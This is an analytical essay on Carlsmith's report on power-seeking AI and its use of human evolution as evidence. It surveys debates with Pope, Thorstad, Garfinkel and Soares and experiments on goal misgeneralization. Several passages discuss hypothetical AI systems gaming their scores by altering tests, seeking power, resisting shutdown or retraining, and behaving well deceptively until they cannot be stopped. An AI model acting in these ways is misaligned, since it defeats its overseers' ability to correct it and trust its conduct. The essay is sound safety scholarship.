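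Pope's argument is good if it identifies the right cause of the mismatch between human desires and genetic fitness. Humans learned from rewards that weren't defined in terms of genetic fitness, and that explanation doesn't apply to a network trained directly on the developers' standard. But evolution also selected only for results, and creatures with various desires could produce the same results, which is true of gradient descent as well. Since both explanations fit humans, we can't tell from the human case how much each contributed to the mismatch. I suspect the first explains much of why the mismatch is so large, in which case the human example exaggerates what to expect from ordinary training.

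Developers could recreate part of this arrangement by building AI systems that learn while they work and remember previous events. Carlsmith notes that people may want such systems, and that it could be difficult to predict and control what they become capable of. Pope doubts that anything like evolution's imbalance would be efficient. He cites a method for training networks to learn new tasks quickly, in which the inner learning process used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, far below evolution's ratio of a billion to one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

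Much of Pope's essay is about the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when AI capabilities suddenly become much more general and alignment methods stop working. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on such a jump, so that part of the essay doesn't affect it. According to *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Pope's argument won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. The response also notes that Pope thinks the evolutionary case doesn't support anyone's position, including his own. Accepting his objection therefore removes a reason to worry about AI, but doesn't provide evidence that AI will be safe.

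### Whether selection failed at all

Jacob Cannell denies that human evolution contains an alignment failure that could carry over to machine learning. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures success by the number of copies of human genes and scores humans more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. He also argues that if intelligent species tended to lose interest in reproducing, the historical record should contain some that built civilizations and then died out, such as dinosaurs or elephants that left ruined cities, but nobody has found any. Cannell acknowledges that this evidence is skewed, since humans wouldn't be here to look for ruins if such failures were too common.

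A commenter on the post objected that natural selection doesn't favor large numbers of genes. It favors genes that become more common *relative to* the alternatives. Suppose that carriers of gene A leave slightly more offspring than noncarriers, but that every copy of A makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Let p be the share of the population that carries A, let 1 + s be the offspring of carriers for each one left by noncarriers, and let k be the factor by which A reduces everyone's reproduction. If offspring simply inherit their parent's version of the gene, the share in the next generation is

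p′ = p(1 + s)k ÷ [p(1 + s)k + (1 − p)k] = p(1 + s) ÷ (1 + ps).

The harm to the species, k, cancels out. With an advantage of 1% (s = 0.01), A grows from 1% of the population to half of it in about 460 generations, even if the species is heading for extinction. On this account, the human population of eight billion is a side effect of selection and doesn't measure its success.

Cannell replied that populations and species also compete and leave successors, so a gene as harmful as A creates pressure for defenses against it. He also thinks the choice of measure hardly matters, because humans don't count as a failure on any reasonable one. His critic thought he was taking an extreme outcome of the search and declaring afterwards that it had been the goal.

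For Carlsmith's purposes, the dispute can be judged from the viewpoint of the imagined designer, who wanted agents that pass on their genes. She would be pleased by the size of the human population but unhappy that people use contraception. Reliable contraception is also recent, so its long-term effect on reproduction isn't known yet. Another commenter put world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 often quoted for a stable population, with many developed countries below that level. People's desires seem to diverge from reproduction most where they have the most control over whether to have children.

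One commenter expected selection to correct the shortfall, since people who love having children will leave more descendants. Another thought that culture now changes too fast for selection to keep up. The second possibility is more worrying for AI, because a process that corrects mistakes slowly may work well for a long time and then fail once its products can change their circumstances faster than it can respond.

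### The defense by Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the analogy central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". They concede that gradient descent and natural selection differ, and an online supplement to the book, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, describes the differences. But they argue that the two share the feature that matters, because both are optimizers that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior".

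Gradient descent is guided by the slope of the loss, and natural selection has no similar guide. But gradient descent has no information about what the parameters mean, or about whether a change that lowers the loss gives the system the intended goal or one that merely correlates with it. "Blindly" is fair in that sense, and this version of the comparison doesn't rely on populations, genomes or death. It is close to the similarity that Carlsmith needs.

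Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much stronger conclusion from human evolution than Carlsmith does. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Mechanize, an AI company with a business interest in the outcome, describes their thesis as the claim that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from human ones, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. According to the analogy, predicting what trained AIs will want will be as hard as it would have been to predict that humans would like ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails. Mechanize objects that this theory isn't testable and that the arguments for it don't rest on evidence.

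Mechanize's objection to the overall thesis has some merit. If the thesis predicts only that AI systems' objectives will be strange in some unforeseeable way, almost any oddity will seem to confirm it. Knowing that a process adjusts parameters blindly also doesn't tell us how far its results will differ from what was intended. But researchers have tested the narrower claim that gradient descent can leave a system competently pursuing the wrong goal, which is easy to test.

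The supplement also contains an argument that has little to do with evolution. Defenders of current methods, including Pope, point out that AI systems learn about human values during training, whereas our ancestors never learned about genetic fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system can predict and imitate friendly creatures without becoming friendly, just as a person can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk. This seems right, but natural selection never trained anyone to imitate a creature that cared about genetic fitness, so the human example can't show what kind of agent training by imitation tends to produce.

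### Experiments with coins and mazes

Carlsmith called the frequency of these problems an open empirical question, and his machine-learning example at the time was a hypothetical maze. Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) produced real cases in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralization is their term for when a trained system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

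Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the hazards and reached the end of the level, but it often missed the coin.

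In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. None of the levels gave it any reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand wall, so more training of the same kind would not have taught it that preference.

This example matches Carlsmith's argument much more closely than human evolution does. The reward captured what the designers wanted, the agent earned it by doing what they wanted, and training acted on the agent directly, with no genome in between. Pope's objection to the human case therefore doesn't apply. The example's weakness is that the agent hardly resembles an APS system. "Keep going right and don't die" is barely a plan, an observer could describe the agent as having a habit instead of a goal, and the agent certainly didn't understand how power would help it.

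Di Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find its goal in mazes. In one test, the mouse chose a gem over a line, which counts as goal misgeneralization if the designers meant it to collect lines but as success if they meant gems. Training data can fail to distinguish between goals that the designers never thought to tell apart, and the system will still end up favoring one of them.

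The remedy was easy in CoinRun. Di Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of levels. The larger the share, the less often the agents missed the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure, then spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level. Agents trained this way could collect coins anywhere in a level. A small amount of variety therefore taught them the right goal for a much wider range of conditions, which is more encouraging than if training had to cover every case.

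*CoinRun* reports another way to correct the failure. After ordinary training, an agent using a method called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") continued to learn in levels where the coin was no longer at the end. It learned to go for the coin without any information about rewards in those levels. Nothing in human evolution corresponds to this. But the method needs experience of the new conditions, and an agent that could do serious damage in those conditions might do it before it had finished learning.

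These experiments strengthen the claim that search can produce the wrong objective, but weaken the claim that such an objective is hard to change. They don't show how often search would produce the wrong objective in APS systems. The researchers deliberately chose an ambiguity and knew where to look for the failure. Developers of an APS system would have neither advantage, and the system might be able to tell that they were looking for a failure.

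### Wanting the score

An AI system can also go wrong by caring too much about its score, which developers call reward hacking. The boat that drove in circles did so because circles earned points. This differs from the human case, in which people don't want what selection rewarded, though it is easy to mistake for more evidence of the same pattern. The human equivalent of a system that wants its score would be a man who donated to every sperm bank he could find because he wanted as many descendants as possible. He would be what the imagined designer had asked for, even if she later regretted it.

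The CoinRun agent resembles ordinary people more than it resembles him. It got no reward for running to the wall once the coin had moved, so it wasn't pursuing reward in any sense that carried over to the new levels. An agent that pursued reward and understood where it came from would have gone for the coin.

The distinction is harder to apply to a language model that cheats on programming tasks, for example by altering the tests that its code has to pass. Training may have given the model the goal of getting a high score, or a broader tendency to cheat that happened to be rewarded. The cheating alone shows only that the scoring had a flaw, which is the same problem with proxies. If the model later behaves badly on a task that has no score, the broader explanation becomes more plausible, and the case looks more like the human one.

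Both kinds of system could be dangerous. In his March 2022 talk, Carlsmith imagined a system that wants high ratings from a person and, in an extreme case, grabs the person's arm to press the "10 out of 10" button.

### The example in Carlsmith's later versions

Carlsmith kept the human example in that talk and relied on it more. The report also uses the starving agents and the maze to illustrate the problem with search, but the main part of the talk uses only the human example. He called it "a classic example" but also "a somewhat complicated one", without explaining the complication. He also made the imagined designer a giant and added that the humans go to the moon as well as use condoms.

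He cautiously concluded from the example that there is a general worry that the same sort of issue will arise in training AI systems. He presented this and the problem with proxies as reasons for pessimism, "or to wonder", about how well people will be able to give a system the objectives they choose. He then discussed other options, such as making systems honest or limiting what they can do. He attached a warning to the example, but in the main part of the talk he left out the report's caveat about how often such problems arise.

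Carlsmith shortened the report for *Essays on Longtermism*, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad published in 2025. *Summary*, another writer's outline of the shorter version that also draws on the full report, compares humanity's possible future position to that of chimpanzees, whose fate depends on a more capable species. This comparison illustrates what happens to the weaker party once objectives conflict, but it gives no reason to expect a conflict, so it can't replace the birth control example in the original argument.

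## Other places where the report reasons from evolution

### Two uses of chimpanzees

Carlsmith also compares humans with chimpanzees in the full report, before he reaches the six premises. He attributes this argument to others, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Humans now largely decide what happens to chimpanzees, more because of their intelligence than their physical strength. If chimpanzees had been able to choose whether to build humans, they should have been careful, so people should be careful about building anything more intelligent than themselves.

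He calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, so a large gap in intelligence doesn't guarantee a large gap in power. He also doubts that intelligence alone explains human dominance. A single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, and the most powerful human actors are groups with technology, such as countries and companies.

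If human power comes from organized groups and accumulated knowledge, an AI system that outperforms any individual may still be weaker than the civilization around it, as Carlsmith says when he discusses how a system might gain power. This is only limited reassurance, because developers already train AI systems on huge amounts of human writing, so the systems don't have to build up a culture from nothing. They could also form groups and use technology.

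Carlsmith gives more weight to the fact that chimpanzees never steered human evolution. Nor did they give rise to humans, since the two species descend from a common ancestor. The comparison is therefore not an example of a creator losing control of its creation. It gives some support to premise 5, on permanent disempowerment, but almost none to premise 3.

The comparison works better later in the report, where Carlsmith argues that AI systems could disempower humanity without any one of them ruling the world. No single person or institution rules the world today, but chimpanzees still have little power relative to humans.

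In his discussion of deployment, Carlsmith imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees much more intelligent than humans. The scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and military strategies, and will if the incentives are right, but they don't care about being helpful and would seize power in some circumstances. Carlsmith argues that people would find it harder and harder not to use them. A Senate candidate who refused their help might lose to one who accepted it, and a pandemic would create strong pressure to let them design a vaccine. As more people relied on them, the chimpanzees would have more opportunities to take power.

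This argument is about why people might deploy a system they have reason to distrust, and it doesn't rely on evolution. Carlsmith assumes that the chimpanzees have selfish goals, so the story can't be evidence that AI systems will have them. The story may persuade readers partly because they already know that animals want food and dislike cages, whereas an AI system has such wants only if its training produces them.

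### Whether AI systems will plan as people do

Carlsmith's main reason for premise 2, on incentives, is that systems that plan and understand power would be useful. Running a company or a research program seems to require predicting the results of different actions and choosing among them. But he warns against relying too much on how humans do things. The constraints and selection processes that shape AI may be very different from those that shaped human evolution, so AI may plan much less than the human case suggests.

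He adds that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities AI systems will need for a task from the abilities humans use for it. He notes that in 2021 it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the strategy game *StarCraft* were doing high-level planning, though one might have expected these tasks to require it, and that self-driving cars got by with little understanding of the wider world.

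Carlsmith also mentions squirrels, which bury nuts for the winter. A squirrel may do this purely by instinct, even though an argument that planning is useful might lead us to expect it to have a plan. Natural selection produced squirrels as well as humans, so if squirrels don't plan, evolution has produced more than one way of preparing for winter.

The warning weakens the case for risk, because instrumental convergence applies to systems that plan. Carlsmith writes that he would find it a substantial comfort if useful work didn't require such systems. But he points out that several systems could plan in combination even if none of them did so alone. To replace a chief executive, a company might use one system to propose strategies, another to predict their effect on earnings, a third to predict whether human judges would consider the strategies legal and ethical, and a fourth to divide the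 chosen strategy into tasks. The combined system would pursue long-term earnings even though no single component did.

A few pages later, in a footnote, Carlsmith uses evolution to support the idea that planning might emerge in a system that developers trained for something else, such as predicting text. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that natural selection "optimized for reproductive capacity so hard" that it eventually produced organisms that explicitly plan, namely humans. This doesn't contradict the earlier warning, because a process can produce planners even if most tasks don't require them.

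Humans are good evidence that a process without foresight can produce creatures that have it, but poor evidence that this will happen whenever selection is strong enough. Natural selection has acted on bacteria for billions of years, over far more generations than it has acted on primates, and bacteria still don't plan. Something about our ancestors' lives must have made the benefits of planning outweigh its drawbacks. So Yudkowsky's remark again raises the question of when planning is useful. Carlsmith seems to agree that usefulness matters, since he expects planning to emerge unintended more often where it is more useful, and he gives usefulness the most weight among his reasons for premise 2.

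He also suggests that the most efficient way to automate many different jobs may be to train general-purpose agents and then adapt them to each job. Developers might train these agents by letting many of them compete, or by a process resembling evolution. Such training would make human evolution a better guide to AI than it is now.

### Power-seeking as an evolved trait

One objection to instrumental convergence is that humans seek power because of how they evolved. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made this objection in 2019 in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. According to its subtitle, AI never needed to evolve and so didn't develop the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. Carlsmith cites them and the psychologist Steven Pinker for the view that natural selection often favored power-seeking directly,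 and that AI systems will not share this history.

Carlsmith replies that some versions of this objection don't address his actual argument. His case for instrumental convergence rests on the usefulness of power, which doesn't depend on a system's history. He doesn't claim that AI systems will seek power because humans do.

Russell had already given LeCun much the same answer in a public exchange after the article appeared. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Russell imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on. In the copy on the French site Parlons Futur, Russell stresses that the robot needs no desire for power and "no built-in survival instinct".

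This answers the claim that power-seeking requires an evolved drive, but it doesn't tell us how often AI systems will seek power. The alignment researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, complained that nobody in the exchange was debating the right question. He thought they should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy for an agent, given the objectives it might have, or that training teaches the agent to seek power.

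An experiment at OpenAI suggests that training can reward the pursuit of resources even if nobody asks for it. As Carlsmith recounts, two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place to keep the seekers out. The seekers then learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room.

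Carlsmith offers the hide-and-seek experiment as a rudimentary example of AI systems discovering that resources are useful. Zador and LeCun could instead say that hiders that secured the ramp won more often, so training strengthened that behavior, much as natural selection may have strengthened ambition in people. Carlsmith admits that it is unclear how much the agents planned, so the experiment doesn't show that a system will work out the value of power by reasoning. But it does cast doubt on the idea that AI systems can't have a history that favors power-seeking, since a competitive game can give them one. Carlsmith similarly says that some proposed training methods resemble evolution.

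The evolutionary objection also supports part of Carlsmith's argument. If natural selection made people want power because power helped their ancestors reproduce, then human ambition is another example of search producing agents that want something correlated with the search criterion. He already lists social status as one such want. In a footnote, he mentions that an AI system might likewise come to value power for its own sake because power was correlated with good performance in training. He sets this possibility aside, but it would be a reason to worry even if instrumental convergence were false.

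Carlsmith also considers the observation that many people don't seem to seek much power. He quotes Pinker, who denies that intelligent agents must become "ruthless conquistadors" and offers women as the counterexample. Carlsmith accepts that power-seeking depends on an agent's abilities, objectives and circumstances as well as on its capacity to plan. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check, but few devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the likely return is too low for the effort. People are also roughly as capable as those around them, and laws and moral commitments restrain them. An AI system might face weaker restraints and find power much easier to get.

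### From useful power to catastrophic power-seeking

Carlsmith's answer to the evolutionary objection puts a lot of weight on the usefulness of power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that usefulness can't carry that weight. He distinguishes three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
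- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeed, will permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

According to Thorstad, the argument for existential risk needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but its defenders often argue only for Goal Realization. For example, he says more money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that most people don't find world domination appealing.

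Carlsmith also argues that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. A system would be willing to disempower humanity only if it cared far too little about avoiding that outcome, or cared so much about something else that it outweighed the harm.

To show that language models are better than this, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. He asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what a system would do because, as Carlsmith argues, a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. Thorstad's stronger point is that many examples of goal misgeneralization rely on very simple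 systems.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power-seeking is likely. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, which Carlsmith cites in a footnote as a formal version of a similar argument. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in the state now, V* is the total reward that the best strategy would collect from there, γ (between 0 and 1) sets how much later rewards count, and E takes the average over the rewards the agent might have. So a powerful position is one from which an agent could do well by many different standards. The theorem concerns what happens when the rewards are shuffled among the states. If one state offers all the options of another and more, then at least as many shuffles make it the more powerful of the two as make it the less powerful. Shutdown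 offers hardly any options, so most shuffles count against it.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that an agent must choose one permanent outcome, either shutdown or one of n alternatives, and assigns each outcome a different value. Shutdown is best in only 1/(n + 1) of the possible ways to shuffle those values among the outcomes, or one in ten if there are nine alternatives.

Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it might, for example, count sheep forever. If Dreamland has m states, then in the simplified case the best outcome lies there in m/(m + n) of the shuffles, a share that approaches 1 as m grows. So either developers can remove much of the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland, or the number of available options is weak evidence of what a system will pursue.

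The second conclusion seems right, and it weakens the counting argument. Thorstad gives the example of an agent choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more value systems that favor crime, but it doesn't make a decent person more likely to hold one. Training, like upbringing, doesn't pick objectives at random. The same objection applies to Carlsmith's count of the objectives that would lead to good behavior in training.

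Thorstad's human examples have limits too. If human ambition is no evidence about AI because evolution explains it so well, human scruples may be no evidence either, since they also owe something to evolution and to upbringing. His refusal to rob a bank shows that an agent can find something useful without pursuing it by every available means, but not that AI systems will have comparable scruples. Carlsmith allows that a system's objectives could rule out unacceptable ways of gaining power, so much of the disagreement is about how hard it would be to instill such objectives, which is the subject of premise 3.

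Catastrophic Goal Pursuit may also require more of each system than Carlsmith's argument does. His fifth premise concerns power-seeking *in aggregate*. Many systems might each take some power without wanting anything like world domination, and together leave humans with almost none. Thorstad's example of a person who doesn't want to rule the world is less reassuring about that outcome.

### Whether Carlsmith treats the human case consistently

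Carlsmith distrusts inferences from humans to AI when he discusses planning, and in his discussion of power-seeking he says his argument doesn't depend on one. But his discussion of goals presents human evolution as an example of what can go wrong. A critic might reasonably suspect him of accepting the human example only where it supports his conclusion.

In his defense, the claims are of different kinds. The claim that AI systems must plan to play *StarCraft* covers every system that plays it, so a single system that plays without planning would refute it. Carlsmith's claim about goals is only that search *can* go wrong, and one example is enough to establish that. He also says that humans are relevant because they too are products of search.

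Carlsmith's other uses of evolution mostly follow the same rule. Yudkowsky's remark shows that selection can produce planners, and a footnote about simulated organisms that evolved to behave differently when tested shows that it can produce behavior that defeats a test. Neither point depends on these outcomes being common. Carlsmith uses the billion-dollar check only to answer people who had brought up human behavior themselves, and he rejects the chimpanzee comparison as a proof even though it would help his case.

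Carlsmith distrusts inferences from human planning to AI planning because different selection processes and constraints shaped humans and AI systems. The case against him is that these differences apply equally to goals, so if they make human planning a poor guide to AI, they should make human goals a poor guide too. Carlsmith doesn't explain why they matter less for goals.

Inferences about abilities may also have a poor record partly because they have been tested more often. By 2021, people had seen machines do many tasks without the abilities that humans use for them, but had seen far fewer systems whose goals they could usefully compare with human ones. Inferences about goals may therefore look more reliable than they are, because they have had little testing.

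Carlsmith considers how often search goes wrong as well as whether it can, because the frequency partly determines how much harder search makes practical PS-alignment. To judge the frequency, he has to rely on reasons other than the example of human evolution.

The defense works if humans are only a counterexample to the idea that a perfect criterion guarantees the right goals. But it fails if human evolution is supposed to make mismatched goals in AI much more probable, because Carlsmith's warning about planning would then apply to goals too. Applied consistently, the warning would lower the estimated risk for both planning and goals, and critics could not use Pinker's example of women or Thorstad's law-abiding professor as evidence that AI systems will be restrained.

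## What the commissioned reviewers said about the evolution argument

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review Carlsmith's draft. In a form titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it asked them to summarize the argument, say whether each part of the report persuaded them, and put a rough probability on each premise. It told them that short answers were fine. Open Philanthropy planned to pass the answers on to Carlsmith to help him improve the next version, but reviewers could also send comments privately. At the end of the form, reviewers decided whether Open Philanthropy could publish their answers and whether it could use their names.

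Ten people let Carlsmith publish their reviews under their names: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ben Levinstein, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda, Nate Soares, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. A software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist let him publish theirs anonymously. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this form. Carlsmith added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023. In October 2023 he added the results of a very similar survey of 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. The company Good Judgment had recruited them with funding from Open Philanthropy.

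Carlsmith wrote replies into some of the reviews. He also summarized each reviewer's main objections in a table, which lists doubts about the comparison with human evolution only under Garfinkel's name.

### If people did want to spread their genes

Garfinkel found the alignment section the least convincing part of the report, and he writes that the comparison with evolution still seems to him "only a little concerning". He accepts that people want many things besides passing on their genes. Someone deciding whether to move abroad, for example, doesn't ask how the move would affect the spread of her genes. But he finds this more reassuring than if evolution had inevitably given people a single-minded drive to pass on their genes, which would suggest that developers have little freedom to shape what AI systems want. The closest parallel to such a drive, he says, would be AI systems that always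 came to want to pass on their own parameters if developers trained them for long enough.

Carlsmith replied that he didn't think he had understood the point. He uses the human case as evidence that selecting a system for doing well on some criterion doesn't necessarily make it try to do well on that criterion. For example, men could have more descendants by donating sperm, but most don't donate. If people did care about spreading their genes, Carlsmith would infer that selection tends to produce agents that pursue whatever they were selected for. That would be comforting, provided developers could find a criterion close enough to what they want.

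The misunderstanding seems to come from an ambiguity in the comparison. In evolution, passing on genes is both the criterion for selection and the way that traits survive. In machine learning the two are separate, because developers choose the criterion, and parameters survive if they do well on it. An AI system that "wants what selection favored" could therefore want either to meet the developers' criterion or to have its own parameters survive. Carlsmith has in mind a system that wants to meet the criterion, while Garfinkel is imagining one that wants its parameters to survive. He is right that this would be alarming, since such a system would have reason to resist retraining.

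Carlsmith's reading is the relevant one for premise 3, because his argument concerns whether a good criterion leads to good objectives. Garfinkel's objection doesn't give us reason to expect that it does. But Garfinkel has a point that selection didn't force people into one narrow goal. The loose connection between the selection criterion and the resulting desires let human desires drift away from genetic fitness, but it might also let developers produce objectives they like, if they learn how to use it.

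### Violence and restraint

Garfinkel also objects to using human ambition as evidence about AI. Carlsmith says that human power-seeking is compatible with the instrumental convergence hypothesis, and mentions the objection that evolution explains it. Garfinkel thinks this objection deserves much more weight. He recalls high-end estimates that the average person who passed on genes committed about a quarter of a murder. (The average would be about that if roughly a quarter of people were killed by others.) He also cites the psychologist David Geary, who describes human evolution as mainly a struggle with other people for control of resources.

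Developers would almost never reward an AI system for murder, but they might often reward it for giving up power, for instance by letting a person switch it off. So Garfinkel learns little from the fact that people seek power. In symbols, let H be the observation that people often seek power aggressively and I the instrumental convergence hypothesis. Evolutionary history makes H likely whether or not I is true, so

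P(H | I) ≈ P(H | not I),

and observing H hardly changes the odds of I. Carlsmith can accept this without giving up his argument, because he bases the hypothesis on the usefulness of power. It does mean that human history shouldn't make anyone more confident in it.

Garfinkel then uses human evolution as a reason for optimism. Our ancestors could gain from violence, but they also suffered retaliation and ostracism. This mixed feedback still led many people to treat some kinds of violence as almost unthinkable. A person who discovered she could achieve a cherished goal by killing an acquaintance with her bare hands would probably refuse. Garfinkel expects consistent feedback against such acts to produce an even stronger and more reliable reaction.

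The report already had a footnote on whether training could stop a system from ever considering murder. Garfinkel said the footnote doesn't address his main suggestion, that a system could consider murder and rate it very poorly, almost regardless of what else the murder would achieve. Carlsmith basically agreed that this might work, and called it one of his main sources of optimism. In his terms, such a system would have "don't murder" among its objectives, and those objectives could be imperfect in other ways without making it seek power.

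He gave several reasons for doubt. Developers would have to define the forbidden kinds of power-seeking well enough to train against them, and a capable system might find something just outside the definition. For example, if they taught it not to kill people, it might freeze them instead. They also couldn't train it to avoid everything that resembles power-seeking, since they would want it to learn useful information and keep itself running. And an aversion that a system learned while it was weaker might not last as it became more capable.

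The human case seems to support both Garfinkel and Carlsmith. A strong aversion to killing can come out of a very mixed history, as Garfinkel says, but it can also have exceptions that aren't visible in ordinary life, which is close to Carlsmith's worry. Many people who would never hurt a neighbor have killed strangers in wars their societies approved of.

### From a wrong goal to world conquest

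Even if search does produce unintended objectives, Garfinkel doubts that they will usually lead to dangerous power-seeking. He imagines developers using human feedback to train an AI system to avoid violence and doors marked "FIRE EXIT". They penalize anything resembling violence in many situations, but the training environment contains only one fire exit, so the system learns to avoid violence everywhere and to avoid that particular door. In a new building it uses the fire exits, which makes it misaligned, but it still doesn't hurt anyone or seek power.

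Carlsmith found the example useful and admitted that the report needed more clarity on this point. He noticed that the system's problem is a missing constraint on how it acts. Instrumental convergence seems to apply more naturally to a system that aims at some result, because power helps achieve results. The report deliberately defines objectives to include both results and constraints on how a system acts.

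Garfinkel gives another example against arguments that count possible objectives. A toy car can leave its engine off or turn it on, and if the engine is on, it can change its speed several times. Suppose it has five choices at each of six later steps. There are then 5⁶ = 15,625 ways to drive and one way to stay parked. If someone assigned values to these outcomes at random, parking would have a 1 in 15,626 chance of being the best. But trainers who want the car parked can give it negative feedback whenever it starts the engine. Adding more speeds would multiply the ways to drive without making the training harder.

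The toy car can't plan and has only one action to avoid, so Garfinkel asks whether the danger could return in more complex systems. He considers the problem with search a possible reason. If every forbidden exit in training has green lettering, a system may learn to avoid only green exit signs and walk through a door with a red one. He accepts that something like this could happen, but not that feedback against all coercion and violence could fail so badly that the system tries to conquer the world. Very few of the ways a system might behave amount to successful conquest, so random gaps in training are unlikely to produce it. Something would have to push systems strongly in that direction, and he doesn't see what would do so.

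Carlsmith answers that an AI system's own planning could push it toward violence, even if its trainers never rewarded any visible violence. Developers might train a scientific AI system and end up with one whose objective is to learn as much science as possible. Such a system might behave well only until nobody could stop it. Until then, trainers would be rewarding good behavior that came from bad motives, so their feedback would no longer correct the system's objective.

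This is a reasonable answer, but Carlsmith calls it "a pretty specific kind of story" and says he would feel much better if he knew that such deception would never occur. The human example also can't support it, because human evolution involved no such deception. This is the point on which the two men disagree most, and Carlsmith has to argue it from what a planning system would find useful.

Garfinkel thinks it's still open whether useful AI systems that don't kill everyone are more like safe planes or like pants that don't explode. Planes crash unless people work hard to prevent it. Anyone could make pants explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible manufacturer will do so by accident. Carlsmith liked this comparison. He thinks much of the worry about AI rests on the belief that power-seeking is a natural way for planning systems to fail, and that "things are really looking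 up" if that belief is false.

### Large collections of AI systems

The human example concerns a single creature with its own desires, but Garfinkel suspects that the AI systems that take over important work may be loose networks of many parts. He cites the International Space Station, which took thousands of people with different skills and many separate pieces of software. If AI systems divided work in a similar way, he thinks human evolution and psychology would be less useful comparisons, and the design of institutions might be a better one. A serious failure could come from how people connected the parts, even if each part had been trained well.

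Carlsmith called this an important point, especially for people who imagine alignment as a matter of one training procedure. He agreed that Google is an agent in some sense, and that nobody would predict its behavior well by treating it as a very powerful human. But he said that if developers have to train programs for basic mental tasks because they can't write them by hand, much of the useful thinking will probably happen inside the trained parts. The problem with search would then still apply to those parts, and developers might also face the difficulties of understanding institutions.

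Garfinkel is uneasy about the word "objectives" for a related reason. He thinks it makes readers imagine single-minded agents. Many agents who plan and understand power, he says, are more like couch potatoes, who play video games, run errands and sometimes think about going to the gym. He compares treating such a person as a balance of objectives to tying thousands of powerful rockets to an object and hoping it stays still. Carlsmith replies that a couch potato does have objectives, such as eating snacks and avoiding hassle, and would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He thinks the hard part is building something as harmless as a couch potato that also outperforms people at science, strategy or hacking.

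This exchange is also relevant to the human example, because people's desires are a loose collection that selection never turned into one consistent goal. People therefore illustrate well how agents can fail to pursue what they were selected for, but they are a less natural example of agents that relentlessly pursue something else.

### Condoms as a warning

Soares estimated the danger to be much higher than Carlsmith did and used the human example to defend his estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he compares the hope that alignment won't be very hard to a programmer's hope that his code won't have bugs. He calls this hope blind optimism, given that humans were "trained" hard for reproductive fitness and "still invent condoms".

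Soares's remark supports premise 3, but his argument needs a weaker claim than his tone suggests. He expects alignment to be too hard to finish between the time one team builds a sufficiently capable AI system and the time somebody deploys one, though he doesn't expect it to be harder than every other technical problem people have faced. He also expects the relevant people to be hurried, badly coordinated and inclined to persuade themselves that all is well.

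Soares himself raises the main objection, that natural selection could perhaps have made people want to maximize their fitness if it had involved monitoring for diverging goals and designing clever training environments to correct them. He answers "Maybe?" but expects such work to take time and require some mastery of a system's internals, especially if the result has to hold up when the system moves from training to the real world.

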